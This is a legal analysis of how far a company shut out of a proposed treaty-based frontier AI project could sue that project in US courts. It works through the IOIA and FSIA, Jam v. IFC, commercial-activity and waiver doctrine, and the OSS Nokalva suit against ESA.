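# Suing an international AI project: immunity from suit and the options of excluded firms

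## What an excluded AI firm would sue, and what immunity means

International organizations, such as the United Nations and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, are bodies that states create by agreement and that have a legal identity separate from their members. They sign contracts, own buildings, hire staff and sometimes sell things, so they can also break contracts and injure people. Unlike companies, most of them have immunity from suit, which means that a court must dismiss a claim against them without considering whether it is sound. Several writers on AI policy now want states to develop frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) through an international organization. A company that lost its business as a result might have no ordinary court to hear its complaint.

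### The project and the firm outside it

A joint AI project, in which several states develop frontier AI together through a treaty body, has so far only been proposed, and the designs differ considerably. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully train advanced AI. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block every outside training run above a set size. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies, a variant of the idea often called "CERN for AI". The most detailed design is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced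 AI. Nine countries would found a body modeled on Intelsat, the treaty organization set up to own a global satellite network, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the development. The author expects most of the specifics to be wrong, but they are concrete enough to show who would be harmed.

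An excluded firm is any developer the project did not choose, and it could lose in several ways. The project could refuse it a contract or a stake; Forethought's draft treaty invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion to join. The firm's own government could deny it a license to train. It might also be unable to buy the most advanced chips, since Forethought suggests a guarantee that chipmakers sell them only to the project. The project could undersell the firm, because states would pay for its training runs and it would offer cheap access to countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Hausenloy and colleagues expect their facility to attract the best researchers and would have them sign non-compete clauses, so researchers who left the firm would take their knowledge of its methods with them and could not return to similar work. The project itself would cause most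 of these harms, but some, above all the training ban, would come from the laws of member states, and a complaint about those belongs against the states.

### Why states grant immunity

Immunity is usually justified as a way to protect an organization's independence. An organization with twenty member states has to be based in one of them, and without immunity that state's courts could freeze its accounts or overturn what the other nineteen had agreed. Courts in different member states could also give it contradictory orders. In a US House debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Providing Appropriate Recognition and Treatment Needed to Enhance Relations Act* (2025), Representative Joaquin Castro argued that immunities keep lawsuits, taxes and other interference from disrupting an organization's work, and that they are reciprocal, since Americans who serve in organizations abroad enjoy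 them as well. *Some Questions About Trump’s Executive Order Granting Privileges and Immunities*, a commentary on the law and policy website Just Security, adds that people with political grievances may sue just to test whether the immunity holds, and that an organization that wins such a case has still spent time and money on it.

These reasons fit a joint AI project unevenly. Immunity is meant for situations like a rival developer asking a judge in one member state to halt a training run that nine governments had approved. The case for immunity is weaker when the project sells services. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* predicts that people will use AGI (AI able to do essentially all economically useful work) mainly for commercial purposes, not military or scientific ones. A body that sells AI services in competition with private firms looks more like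 a state-owned company than a UN agency, and foreign states lost their immunity in US courts for that sort of trade decades ago. Another objection is that the burden of immunity falls on outsiders, since member states can settle their disputes with the project in its governing board, where the excluded firm has no seat.

### Where immunity comes from

The first possible source of immunity is the constituent treaty, which creates the organization. Its members can write immunity into the treaty or add it later in a protocol. CERN's members added a protocol in 2004 and opened it to non-member states that have agreements with CERN, according to the CERN Courier's *New protocol accords CERN wider international status* (2004). A treaty binds only the states that join it, and even in those states it may not be enough to secure immunity. US courts apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing,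 meaning that it needs no further act of Congress. Just Security made a similar point about the Board of Peace, a body the Trump administration launched in 2026 for peace-building in Gaza and possibly elsewhere. Its charter calls for immunities in the countries where it operates, but Congress would have to authorize them in the United States.

A headquarters agreement is a separate contract between the organization and its host state. It usually covers practical details, such as when the police may enter the premises, and applies only in that state. The third source of immunity is a national statute, which is often decisive in a United States lawsuit.

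The last source of immunity is custom. Some argue that states have treated international organizations as immune so consistently, and from such a sense of legal duty, that the practice now binds even states that have signed no treaty. Custom is the weakest of the four sources because courts and scholars disagree about whether it gives organizations immunity, though it is settled that it does so for foreign states. It matters most when an organization is sued in a country that never joined its treaty and has no statute covering it.

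Sources of immunity can overlap. President Trump extended US statutory immunity to the Board of Peace in the White House's *Executive Order 14375* (2026), which specified that the grant would not reduce any immunity the Board had or might later get from other law. A plaintiff who defeats one source of immunity may therefore still have to defeat another.

### Immunity from suit, immunity from execution, and liability

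A court that upholds an organization's immunity from suit does not decide who was right. The organization still owes whatever it owed before, and it can pay voluntarily, agree to arbitration, or waive its immunity and let the case go ahead. Freedom from liability, by contrast, means that the defendant broke no legal duty. If Congress exempted a joint AI project from antitrust law, an excluded firm would lose its antitrust claim even if the project fully waived its immunity.

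Immunity from execution stops a plaintiff who has won a lawsuit from seizing the defendant's property, which for an AI project would mean its bank accounts, chips and data centers. Lawyers treat consent to be sued and consent to seizure as separate, so a firm can hold a valid judgment and have no way to collect.

Under the U.S. International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 (IOIA), in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, an organization is immune from suit and "every form of judicial process" unless it expressly waives that immunity for a particular proceeding or in a contract. The Act also makes its property immune from search and confiscation, and its archives inviolable. The protection of archives could hurt a firm that alleged theft of its technology, because much of the proof would probably be in the project's own files.

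### How the IOIA works

An organization must meet two conditions to receive any benefits under the IOIA. The United States must participate in it, either under a treaty or under an act of Congress that authorizes participation or appropriates money for it, and the president must designate it by executive order. The National Archives' *Executive Order 9698* (1946), issued by President Truman, opens with a finding that the United States took part in the listed organizations by treaty or act of Congress. Presidents have since designated more than 80 organizations, including the International Monetary Fund, the International Pacific Halibut Commission, the International Atomic Energy Agency, Intelsat, and ITER, the fusion reactor project in France that writers on AI often cite as a model alongside CERN.

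Under the statute, the president can also withhold or withdraw particular immunities, or attach conditions to them, in light of what the organization does. The police organization INTERPOL, for example, is on the list with "limited privileges". He may revoke a designation if the organization abuses its position "or for any other reason". The U.S. Code lists eleven organizations that lost their designation by executive order, but these revocations look routine, since the organizations had closed or been replaced by a successor. For an excluded firm, this power is a political remedy with little history of use against a working organization. The firm would be asking the president to expose to lawsuits a project that his own government would largely control under Forethought's design.

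Congress can extend the IOIA to bodies that fail the participation test. It did so for the African Union, which the United States does not belong to, and for the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which Just Security notes is not a "public international organization" in the statute's sense. A court might also doubt whether an AI project that gives companies a share is public enough to qualify. CERN is not a designated organization, but in September 2025 the House passed a bill to let the president extend the IOIA to it, partly to ease its work on a $3 billion neutrino experiment in the United States. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Castro, 2026) offered the same text again in June 2026, so the bill had apparently not become law by then. A joint AI project that the United States stayed out of would need similar legislation.

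A firm might also challenge the designation itself, as the Board of Peace shows. In his order of January 16, 2026, Trump found that the United States participates in the Board "within the meaning of" the IOIA. But he never sent the Board's charter to the Senate as a treaty, and Just Security could find no act of Congress that authorized or funded participation. Earlier presidents usually named the statute they relied on. The 2007 order for ITER cites two, and the 1997 order for the World Trade Organization cites the act that approved its founding agreements. But a 2015 order for the International Renewable Energy Agency cites only the Constitution, US laws in general and the IOIA. Just Security still considers it much more plausible that the Board fails the IOIA's participation test than that it passes.

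If a president set up a joint AI project by executive agreement and designated it the same week, an excluded firm could make the same argument, but it would probably not work for long. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and under its plan the United States would invest in proportion to its 52% share. No president could fund that share without Congress, and an appropriation for US participation would by itself satisfy the statute.

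### Absolute and restrictive immunity

The IOIA gives a designated organization the "same immunity" from suit that foreign governments have, and that immunity has shrunk since 1945. In 1945 it was close to absolute immunity, under which no suit can proceed unless the defendant consents. In the Tate Letter of 1952, the State Department's acting legal adviser, Jack Tate, announced that the department would keep supporting immunity for a foreign state's public acts but not for its commercial ones. Congress wrote this narrower rule, known as restrictive immunity, into the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (FSIA), which denies immunity in suits based upon commercial activity with a specified link to the United States.

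The Supreme Court held in 2019 that an organization designated under the IOIA has the immunity foreign governments have today, not the immunity they had in 1945. The U.S. government's *full amicus curiae brief* had argued for this reading in the case, which was against the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private business. An organization may still have absolute immunity from another source, such as its founding treaty.

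A supplier with an unpaid bill cannot sue an organization that has absolute immunity, but probably can sue one that has restrictive immunity. Restrictive immunity still blocks suits by people who object to the organization's public decisions. A joint AI project would sell access to models, as any AI company does, and also decide who may train them, which is closer to what a government does. An excluded firm's complaint is likely to involve both activities.

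### The excluded firm's lawsuit

Suppose that a US company trains frontier models and sells access to them to American businesses. The United States and its partners then create a joint AI project by treaty and ban frontier training by anyone else. The project turns down the company's application to become one of its developers. The company sues the project and makes four claims:

1. **Antitrust violations.** The project agreed with chip makers and cloud providers to cut the company off, and it now monopolizes the market for frontier models.
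2. **Interference with customers.** The project's staff persuaded the company's customers to break their contracts and switch.
3. **Breach of contract.** Before the ban, the project had licensed the company's software for testing models. It kept using the software and stopped paying.
4. **Misuse of trade secrets.** Engineers who left for the project took the company's training methods with them, and the project uses those methods in its own models.

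The project's seat and computers are in the United States in version A and in Geneva in version B. In both versions, the company, its customers and its lost sales are in the United States.

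## Jam v. IFC: the 2019 ruling and why the plaintiffs still lost

Whether any of the company's four claims could get past immunity in a US court depends mostly on *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. In that case, fishermen and farmers sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private lending arm, over a power plant in India. They won the 2019 Supreme Court ruling on restrictive immunity but later lost in the lower courts because of a rule about what a lawsuit is "based upon". An excluded firm would face the same rule.

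### The power plant and the loan

The Tata Mundra plant burns coal on the coast of Gujarat, in western India. A subsidiary of the Indian company Tata Power built it at an estimated cost of $4.14 billion, and in 2008 the IFC lent $450 million toward it. The trial judge described the loan's conditions in detail in *Jam et al v. International Finance Corporation* (Bates, 2020). The borrower had to follow an environmental and social action plan. The IFC had to approve the construction plan, schedule and budget before it paid out any money, and it could inspect the site afterward. Where the loan agreement was made later mattered a great deal in the case. The IFC's staff negotiated it in Mumbai, its board approved it in Washington, and the parties signed it in India.

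According to the plaintiffs, the plant's cooling system pours hot water into the sea and has destroyed much of the fish catch. They also say that salt water has seeped into the wells and that dust from a nine-mile coal conveyor settles on crops and drying fish. They first complained to the IFC's own ombudsman. Its 2013 audit found that the IFC had overlooked risks to fishing communities and supervised the project poorly, according to *Budha Ismail Jam, et al v. IFC*, a history of the case by EarthRights International, which represented the plaintiffs. The IFC rejected most of the findings, and the ombudsman could not make it act on them.

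In April 2015 the fishermen and farmers, together with a fishworkers' union and a village government, sued the IFC in federal court in Washington, where it has its headquarters. They claimed negligence, nuisance, trespass and breach of contract, and asked for damages and a court order. They did not sue the power company.

### The earlier rule: near-absolute immunity

Judge John Bates dismissed the suit in 2016 because precedent required it. In 1998 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington, had held that the IOIA gives organizations the nearly absolute immunity that foreign governments had in 1945. In that case, reprinted in FindLaw's *Atkinson v. The Inter-American Development Bank*, Janet Atkinson's former husband owed her more than $100,000 after their divorce. He had moved to Jamaica with everything he owned except his future salary from the bank, and she wanted a court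 to make the bank pay her out of his wages. Her lawyers argued that paying staff is a commercial activity, for which a foreign government would no longer be immune.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that the IOIA borrows its standard from the law on foreign governments, but thought Congress had borrowed that law as it stood in 1945. Its main reason was that the president can limit or withdraw an organization's immunity. If Congress had given the president the job of keeping immunities up to date, it probably did not also want them to change automatically. A 1945 Senate report supported this reading, since it mentioned that the president could adjust the privileges of an organization that took up commercial activities. In a later defamation case, the D.C. Circuit (2001) recognized only a waiver by the organization and action by the president as limits on an organization's immunity.

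The D.C. Circuit followed *Atkinson* again in 2017 and ruled against the Indian plaintiffs, though Judge Nina Pillard wrote separately that the court had taken "a wrong turn" with that 1998 decision. Another appeals court had already refused to follow *Atkinson* in a suit against the European Space Agency. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in 2018.

### "Same immunity": the Supreme Court's reasoning

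In *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the Supreme Court of the United States ruled for the plaintiffs by seven votes to one. Chief Justice John Roberts read the words "same immunity" as a lasting link between organizations and foreign governments, so that when the rules for governments change, the rules for organizations change too. He reasoned that Congress could have written "absolute immunity" if it had wanted a fixed level, just as it made organizations' property immune from search in the same part of the IOIA without tying that protection to what foreign governments receive. Roberts also cited the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gave all citizens the same right to make contracts and own property "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Courts have understood that as a promise of continuing equality, even if the rights of white citizens change.

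The reference canon, an old rule of interpretation, supported the same conclusion. When a statute cites another statute by title or section number, it adopts the text as it stood when the citing statute was enacted. When it refers to a general subject, it adopts the law on that subject as it stands when the question arises. Roberts thought that "the immunity enjoyed by foreign governments" plainly referred to a general subject, and that Congress was telling courts to apply the current rules. He answered *Atkinson* by noting that presidents had used their power to adjust immunity for one organization at a time, such as INTERPOL or Intelsat, and that this power could easily coexist with general rules that also changed. The State Department had taken the view since 1977 that the immunity of international organizations was linked to that of foreign governments.

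The IFC's strongest objection was that development banks work by lending, so an exception for commercial activity might cover nearly everything they do, and foreign plaintiffs would flood American courts. Judges in one country would then second-guess what the IFC's 184 members had decided together. Roberts called these fears "inflated". He wrote that the IOIA sets only a default, and that an organization's founding treaty can give it more immunity. The treaties of the International Monetary Fund and some others do this, but the IFC's does not. Some lending, such as conditional loans to governments, may not be commercial. A plaintiff must also show that the commercial activity is sufficiently connected to the United States and that the suit is based upon that activity. The US government, which had supported the plaintiffs on the meaning of the IOIA, told the Court it had "serious doubts" that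 they could show their suit was based upon such activity.

The most useful of these replies for a joint AI project is that the IOIA sets only a default level of immunity. The project's founders would draft their treaty knowing about the *Jam* ruling, and could ask for absolute immunity if they wanted it.

### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer dissented alone, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh took no part. Breyer did not think grammar could settle the question, because "as is enjoyed" could mean enjoyed when Congress passed the law or when somebody sues, and the reference canon is only a rule of thumb. He looked instead at what Congress was trying to do.

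In 1945 the United States had just helped found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and other bodies, and several of their founding agreements required members to give them broad immunity. Congress passed the IOIA partly to keep those promises. Breyer's best example was the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, which shipped billions of pounds of food, clothing and supplies to people freed from Nazi rule. The United States required it to spend about 67% of its budget on American goods and services, so it depended on contracts made there. Breyer found it hard to believe that Congress meant to protect such an agency from commercial suits only until the State Department changed its policy on foreign governments.

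Breyer also argued that the commercial exception takes more immunity from an international organization than from a state. Only some of what a government does is commercial, but an international organization usually has one mission, and if it carries out that mission by buying, lending or selling, it may lose its immunity for most of its work. National judges applying their own country's liability rules could then shape policies that belong to all the members. Breyer preferred that organizations handle complaints in other ways, such as arbitration, inspection panels and partial waivers.

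Breyer also objected to the ruling's effect on the president's power to adjust immunity. Under the old reading, an organization started with full immunity, and the president could remove it where it was doing harm. The new reading removes immunity for commercial activity, and nothing in the IOIA lets anyone restore it. Roberts answered that a treaty can add immunity, but this did not satisfy Breyer, because many treaties are not self-executing and would also need an act of Congress. The United Nations relied on the IOIA until 1970, when the United States ratified the convention that gives it full immunity.

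Breyer's history is persuasive, and his point about single-mission organizations applies well to a joint AI project. His worry about treaties matters less for such a project, because Congress would have to fund the American share anyway and could include the immunity in the same bill.

### The three clauses and the gravamen test

Since 2019, then, a plaintiff who sues a designated organization has needed one of the exceptions in the FSIA. The commercial activity exception, 28 U.S.C. 1605(a)(2), has three clauses. It lifts immunity when a suit is based upon any of the following:

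1. a commercial activity that the defendant carries on in the United States;
2. something the defendant did in the United States in connection with its commercial activity elsewhere;
3. something the defendant did abroad in connection with its commercial activity abroad, if this has a "direct effect" in the United States.

The first clause requires "substantial contact" with the United States. Under all three clauses, whether an activity is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose. A government that buys boots for its army is therefore engaged in commerce, even though equipping an army is a governmental purpose.

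All three also depend on the words "based upon", which the Supreme Court has interpreted in two cases about Americans injured abroad. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), a government hospital in Saudi Arabia recruited Scott Nelson in the United States. He said that after he reported safety defects at the hospital, Saudi officials detained and tortured him. The recruitment was commercial and took place in the United States, but the Court held that the suit was based upon the alleged detention and torture, which were not commercial. The hiring had led to his injuries but would not have entitled him to any relief on its own. Nelson also claimed that the hospital should have warned him of the danger when it hired him. The Court called this a "semantic ploy", because almost anyone hurt by a foreign government could rewrite the complaint as a failure to warn.

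*OBB Personenverkehr AG v. Sachs* (2015) concerned a woman who bought a rail pass from a travel agent in the United States and fell from a station platform in Austria, where a train crushed her legs. The appeals court had let her sue because the sale of the pass was one element of her claim. The Supreme Court rejected that approach and told courts to look for the gravamen, or core, of the suit. It found the core of her suit in the conduct that "actually injured" her, since the sale of the pass was not wrongful by itself. The Court added in a footnote that conduct in the United States might count for more in other kinds of commercial case.

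### Why the injury lay in India

When *Jam* returned to Judge Bates, he rejected both sides' simple tests for what a suit is "based upon" in a February 2020 ruling. The IFC argued that a suit is always based upon the last act that caused the injury. The plaintiffs argued that only the defendant's own conduct counts, and that the IFC had made its decisions in Washington. To challenge the IFC's test, Bates imagined IFC technicians in the United States controlling the plant's cooling by computer and accidentally causing a fire. Workers burned in India might then have a suit based upon conduct in the United States.

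He still dismissed the case. Since the loan agreement contained many safeguards, he reasoned, the plaintiffs were really objecting to the IFC's failure to enforce them at the plant, not to the loan itself. They had not shown that this failure took place in the United States.

To fix this, the plaintiffs asked to amend their complaint to allege that approving the loan was itself negligent and that the IFC had supervised the project from Washington. Bates refused in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, August 2020) and changed his reasoning. He now thought he had given too little weight to the conduct that actually injured the plaintiffs, which would usually be the gravamen even when a third party was responsible for it. Here the power company had built and run the plant, so more detail about the IFC's decisions in Washington could not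 help.

The D.C. Circuit agreed in July 2021. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, Judge Judith Rogers (2021) compared the loan to the rail pass, because paying out the money would not have been wrongful without the plant's operation in India. She accepted for the sake of argument that the plant could not have been built without the IFC, but held that this made no difference. She denied that the court was adopting a "last harmful act" rule and limited the holding to this complaint. The court also stood by its earlier ruling that the IFC had not waived its immunity. Judge Raymond Randolph added that nearly all corporations make big decisions at headquarters, so a general allegation that they did so cannot bring a foreign injury into an American court.

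In January 2022 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case again. Herz, Simons and colleagues, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argued that four other appeals courts look only at the defendant's own acts. One of their examples was *Callejo v. Bancomer* (1985), in which a Mexican state-owned bank repaid American depositors in devalued pesos because new Mexican regulations required it. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that the suit was based upon the bank's breach of contract, not the regulations. Rogers had dismissed such cases because their facts were different, they predated *Sachs*, or both.

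The petition also warned that the ruling could affect cases far beyond India. The first clause covers activity carried on "by the foreign state", so the petitioners argued that if a suit is based upon a third party's conduct, the defendant stays immune even when everything happened in the United States. This is an advocate's reading, and Rogers rested her decision on where the conduct took place. But Bates's second opinion gives the reading some support, and it would cause serious trouble for an excluded firm if courts adopted it.

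The Supreme Court denied the petition on April 25, 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2022). A denial does not mean the Court agrees with the ruling below, and other appeals courts remain free to disagree with it. The D.C. Circuit declined to reopen the case that June, and in seven years no court had considered whether the IFC had done anything wrong.

### The other exceptions

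The FSIA's remaining exceptions also apply to designated organizations, but most would give an excluded firm little help. The exception for noncommercial torts covers claims for money over injury, death or loss of property in the United States. A typical case is a car accident with an embassy driver. But Congress kept immunity for discretionary functions (choices that involve policy judgment), even when the defendant abuses its discretion. A joint AI project's decision about which developers to admit would almost certainly be such a choice. Congress also kept immunity for certain wrongs, including misrepresentation and interference with contract rights. This rules out the company's second claim under the tort exception, though not under the commercial one.

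The D.C. Circuit requires the entire tort to occur in the United States. In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland said the Ethiopian government had infected his home computer with spyware, and the court held Ethiopia immune because part of the wrong had happened abroad. A project in Geneva that misused trade secrets there would have the same defense.

The expropriation exception applies when property was taken in violation of international law and has a specified commercial link to the United States. A company would have difficulty using this exception to challenge a training ban as a taking of its business, because its own government would have imposed the ban. The Supreme Court held in *Federal Republic of Germany v. Philipp* (2021) that the exception does not cover a state's taking of its own nationals' property.

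The arbitration exception lets courts enforce certain arbitration agreements and the resulting awards. It is valuable to a firm that has a contract with an arbitration clause, but a firm that the project never dealt with cannot use it.

### Is a joint AI project engaged in commerce?

Training a frontier model and selling access to it looks commercial, because the test is whether private parties engage in that type of activity, and private companies do. Claiming to train models for the safety of humanity would not help the project, since purpose does not count.

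The ban on frontier training outside the project slightly complicates the question of immunity. Courts often ask whether the defendant is using powers that private citizens also have, and under the ban private citizens can't legally do frontier training. The project could argue that training has become a government function, like printing money. This is probably wrong, because a state with a legal monopoly on liquor is still engaged in commerce when it sells liquor. If the argument worked, any government could recover its immunity by outlawing its competitors.

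Some of the project's sales are less clearly commercial. Forethought's plan includes cheap access for countries that agree not to train frontier models. An AI company may forbid customers to use its product to build rival models, but it does not negotiate with states over what their laws allow. These deals resemble the conditional loans to governments that Roberts thought might fall outside the commercial activity exception.

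Whether a firm can sue over being refused entry is a harder question, and the closest ruling is bad for the firm. *Rosenkrantz v. Inter-American Development Bank* (Henderson, 2022) concerned a bank that finances public projects in Latin America and the Caribbean. After investigating customs contracts in Barbados, the bank concluded that two businessmen had engaged in prohibited practices, a category that includes fraud and corruption. It barred them and a company one of them controlled from its projects for four to ten years. They sued, claiming that the bank had breached a contract by breaking its own procedures.

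Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, writing for the D.C. Circuit, held that the complaint was really about how the bank had run its disciplinary process, and that this was not commercial. The bank's power came from its charter, and it could punish people with whom it had no contract. Other development banks might follow its lead and shut a firm out of the whole market. She wrote that the ability to do that was plainly a power "peculiar to sovereigns".

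A joint AI project would quote that line in its briefs. The line is too broad on its own, because private monopolists also drive rivals out of markets, and antitrust law exists to stop them. The bank's conduct resembled a government's mainly because it investigated, judged and punished outsiders under a treaty mandate to protect public money, as governments do with their own contractors.

So the answer probably depends on how the project excludes the firm. If it turns down the firm's bid to become a developer, it is doing ordinary business, as a customer choosing a supplier. If it denies the firm a license to train, it is regulating. If it rejects the firm on security grounds after a formal review required by the treaty, the case would be close to *Rosenkrantz*, even if the firm lost only a contract.

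### The four claims in Washington and Geneva

Both versions of the project assume that the president has designated it under the IOIA and that its treaty adds no further immunity. In version A, with the project's seat and computers in the United States, the company would rely on the clause about commercial activity carried on there. In version B, with both in Geneva, it would mostly need the clause about direct effects. The Indian plaintiffs did not invoke that clause, because their losses were in India. The company is in a better position because its losses are in the United States.

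However, a lost sale is not always a direct effect. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an effect is direct if it follows as an immediate consequence of what the defendant did. Argentina had postponed bond payments due in New York, and the Court found that the missing payments were a direct effect. Courts are generally unwilling to find one merely because an American company lost money.

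The contract claim, over the unpaid software license, is the safest. Henderson repeated the settled view that backing out of a contract is something a private party in a market does, and the project did so on its own. The claim should get past immunity in version A, but in version B the result could depend on where payment was due. If the license called for payment into an American bank account, the facts almost exactly match *Weltover*. If the money was due in Switzerland, the company could well lose. The damages would be the unpaid license fees, a small part of what the company lost by being excluded.

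The trade secrets claim is also fairly strong in version A. The project would say that the suit is based upon the conduct of the engineers, since they took the methods. But knowingly using stolen secrets is itself a wrong, unlike lending money to a power company. In version B the project trains its models in Geneva, and a court might place the core of the suit there. The company would answer that the project sells the resulting models to American customers and directly takes sales from the company. That argument is reasonable, but *Sachs* shows that a sale in the United States does not help much when the wrong happened elsewhere.

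The third-party problem from *Jam* becomes serious with the interference claim. The conduct is commercial, because competitors poach customers all the time. But it was the customers who broke their contracts, and a sales pitch does no harm unless somebody acts on it. On a narrow reading of Rogers's opinion, this does not matter in version A, because the pitch, the broken contracts and the injury were all in the United States. On the petitioners' reading, the project could still be immune. In version B, the company would do best to show that the project's staff came to the United States to win the customers over, which would bring in the clause about acts performed there. If the staff worked by telephone from Geneva, the company would have to argue that the customers' departure was an immediate consequence of the calls.

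The antitrust claim is worth the most and is the most likely to fail. Private firms make exclusive deals with suppliers, and courts have treated collusion by state-owned companies as commercial. Herz and colleagues cite a suit over the price of television parts, in which a Chinese state enterprise lost its immunity because its alleged price-fixing abroad had an effect in the United States. That helps the company in version B. In both versions, however, the project would reply that the company went out of business because of the training ban, since a developer that is not allowed to train models has little use for chips. The ban is an act of government, imposed by the member states. A court that accepted this argument would treat the supply deals much as the Supreme Court treated the rail pass. The company would cite *Callejo*, where the bank had no immunity even though government regulations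 led to its breach. But *Callejo*'s approach to immunity is not the law in Washington, and the depositors in that case still lost, on the separate ground that American courts should not sit in judgment on Mexico's regulations.

The US government might also take the project's side. EarthRights International notes that the government opposed absolute immunity in *Jam* in 2018, but urged the trial court to dismiss the case in 2019. It would have more reason to seek dismissal of a suit against a project in which it held 52% of the votes.

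*Sachs* discourages courts from analyzing a complaint claim by claim, at least when all the claims arise from one episode. If the company puts everything into a single suit about its exclusion, a judge may decide that the whole suit is based upon the ban. The company would therefore be wise to sue separately over the unpaid software license, which has nothing to do with the ban.

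## Two suits that got past immunity: a software firm against ESA and doctors against PAHO

The company's claim over its unpaid software license has a close precedent. In 2008 a New Jersey software company sued the European Space Agency (ESA) over software it had licensed to the agency, and two courts let the suit go ahead. Ten years later, Cuban doctors sued the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the World Health Organization's regional office for the Americas, over a program they described as forced labor. The doctors' case may matter more to an excluded firm, because PAHO had made its agreements with governments, not with the doctors.

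### A license dispute with ESA

OSS Nokalva supplied ESA with tools for writing software under four licenses signed between 1996 and 2004. Each license prohibited ESA from passing the software on without the company's written consent. The company said that ESA had given it to third parties anyway, including possible customers, and had not paid for all of it. It sued for breach of contract, negligence, conversion (the wrongful use of someone else's property) and interference with its customer relationships.

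In the first license, the parties crossed out a clause consenting to New Jersey's courts and agreed to arbitrate in Princeton instead. The other three licenses kept a clause consenting to those courts. When the company sued, ESA claimed absolute immunity. It argued that the clause did not count because only its Council, in which the member states sit, could waive immunity, and the employees who signed the licenses had no authority to do so. ESA later added that it had agreed to the clause by mistake.

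In *OSS Nokalva, Inc. v. European Space Agency* (Cooper, 2009), the trial judge followed *Atkinson* and held that ESA had absolute immunity. The company could therefore continue its suit only if ESA had waived that immunity.

### How courts find a waiver

An organization can waive immunity for one proceeding, in a contract, or through a standing waiver in its treaty. American courts have read some very broad treaty waivers narrowly. The leading case is *Mendaro v. World Bank* (Wilkey, 1983). Susana Mendaro, an Argentine researcher at the bank, sued it for sexual harassment and discrimination after her appointment ended in 1979. The bank's founding treaty allows lawsuits in any member country where the bank has an office, and it bars only suits by member states and seizure of the bank's property before a final judgment. Mendaro reasonably argued that it allowed everything else.

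Judge Malcolm Wilkey disagreed. He reasoned that immunity exists to help an organization do its work, so its members would probably waive it only for a "corresponding benefit". The World Bank benefits when lenders, borrowers and suppliers can sue it, because otherwise it would have to pay cash for its office equipment. But lawsuits by its staff would bring no comparable benefit and would expose it to the conflicting employment laws of the countries where it operated. Wilkey therefore held that the bank was immune from suits by employees, although the treaty did not say so.

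Later courts have asked whether letting this type of plaintiff bring this type of suit would help the organization in the long run. In *Salah N. Osseiran v. International Finance Corporation* (Randolph, 2009), a Lebanese businessman had negotiated for two months to buy the IFC's 11% stake in a Beirut company. The IFC sent him a draft contract, declined to sign it, and planned to sell to a higher bidder. He claimed that the IFC had broken a promise he relied on and revealed talks it had agreed to keep secret. The D.C. Circuit held that the IFC's charter waived immunity from both claims, even without a signed contract, because investors are more willing to negotiate with an organization if they expect it to treat them fairly. The IFC objected that his claims were legally invalid, but Judge Randolph answered that immunity does not depend on whether the claims would succeed.

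This test is harder to meet for people who have no business with the organization. Cooper discussed a case in which a contractor could sue the Inter-American Investment Corporation for unpaid work, but not for defamation or interference with business, because allowing those claims would not benefit the organization. The Indian fishermen who sued the IFC in *Jam* had made no deal with it, and they also failed the test. Letters Blogatory, a law blog, notes that the IFC's charter has the same wording as the World Bank's, and that the test covers transactions the other side would refuse to enter without a waiver.

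Cooper applied the test to a different kind of text, ESA's convention, which makes ESA immune unless its Council waives immunity. The Council has a "duty to waive" when immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not harm ESA. Cooper thought a waiver would benefit ESA, because suppliers would hesitate to deal with it if it could break its promises freely. She therefore concluded that ESA had waived its immunity, including for the tort claims, which arose from the same licenses.

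This reasoning is weak, because a duty to waive immunity is not a waiver and the convention leaves the decision to the Council. The clause in the three later licenses was a better basis, but Cooper did not decide whether it was valid. She did note that ESA's employees had knowingly negotiated the licenses over eight years and had acted as if they were binding.

### Restrictive immunity, nine years before *Jam*

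The Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, reached the same result for a different reason in *Oss Nokalva, Inc. v. European Space Agency* (Sloviter, 2010). Judge Dolores Sloviter held that ESA had only restrictive immunity, so she did not need to decide whether it had waived anything. She interpreted "same immunity" as the Supreme Court later did in *Jam*, relying on the same reference canon.

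She added two arguments of her own. Presidents had designated 39 of the 80 organizations then covered by the IOIA after Congress passed the FSIA in 1976, and she thought it unreasonable to assume that those 39 had received an immunity that foreign governments no longer had. She also pointed out that the company could have sued Germany if Germany had signed the licenses alone. She saw no good reason to protect a group of states more than any one of them, and thought that doing so might encourage governments to escape their obligations by acting through organizations.

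This second argument is useful to an excluded firm. If a US government agency ran its own AI project and broke the firm's software license, the firm could sue for damages, because Congress allows contract claims against the government. It would be odd if the firm lost that right because eight other countries joined the project.

ESA did not dispute that the licenses were commercial activity, so the court did not have to identify the gravamen of the suit. The ruling let the suit continue but did not decide whether ESA had breached the licenses. German courts, however, upheld ESA's immunity when contract workers sued it.

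Since *Jam*, a plaintiff with a commercial claim often does not need a waiver. A waiver still helps a great deal, because the claim then needs no particular link to the United States. The company in *Osseiran* was incorporated in Guernsey and based in Beirut, and Randolph never asked how closely the sale was connected to America. In version B, where the project is in Geneva and may owe the license fee in Switzerland, a clause consenting to American courts could save a contract claim that would otherwise fail.

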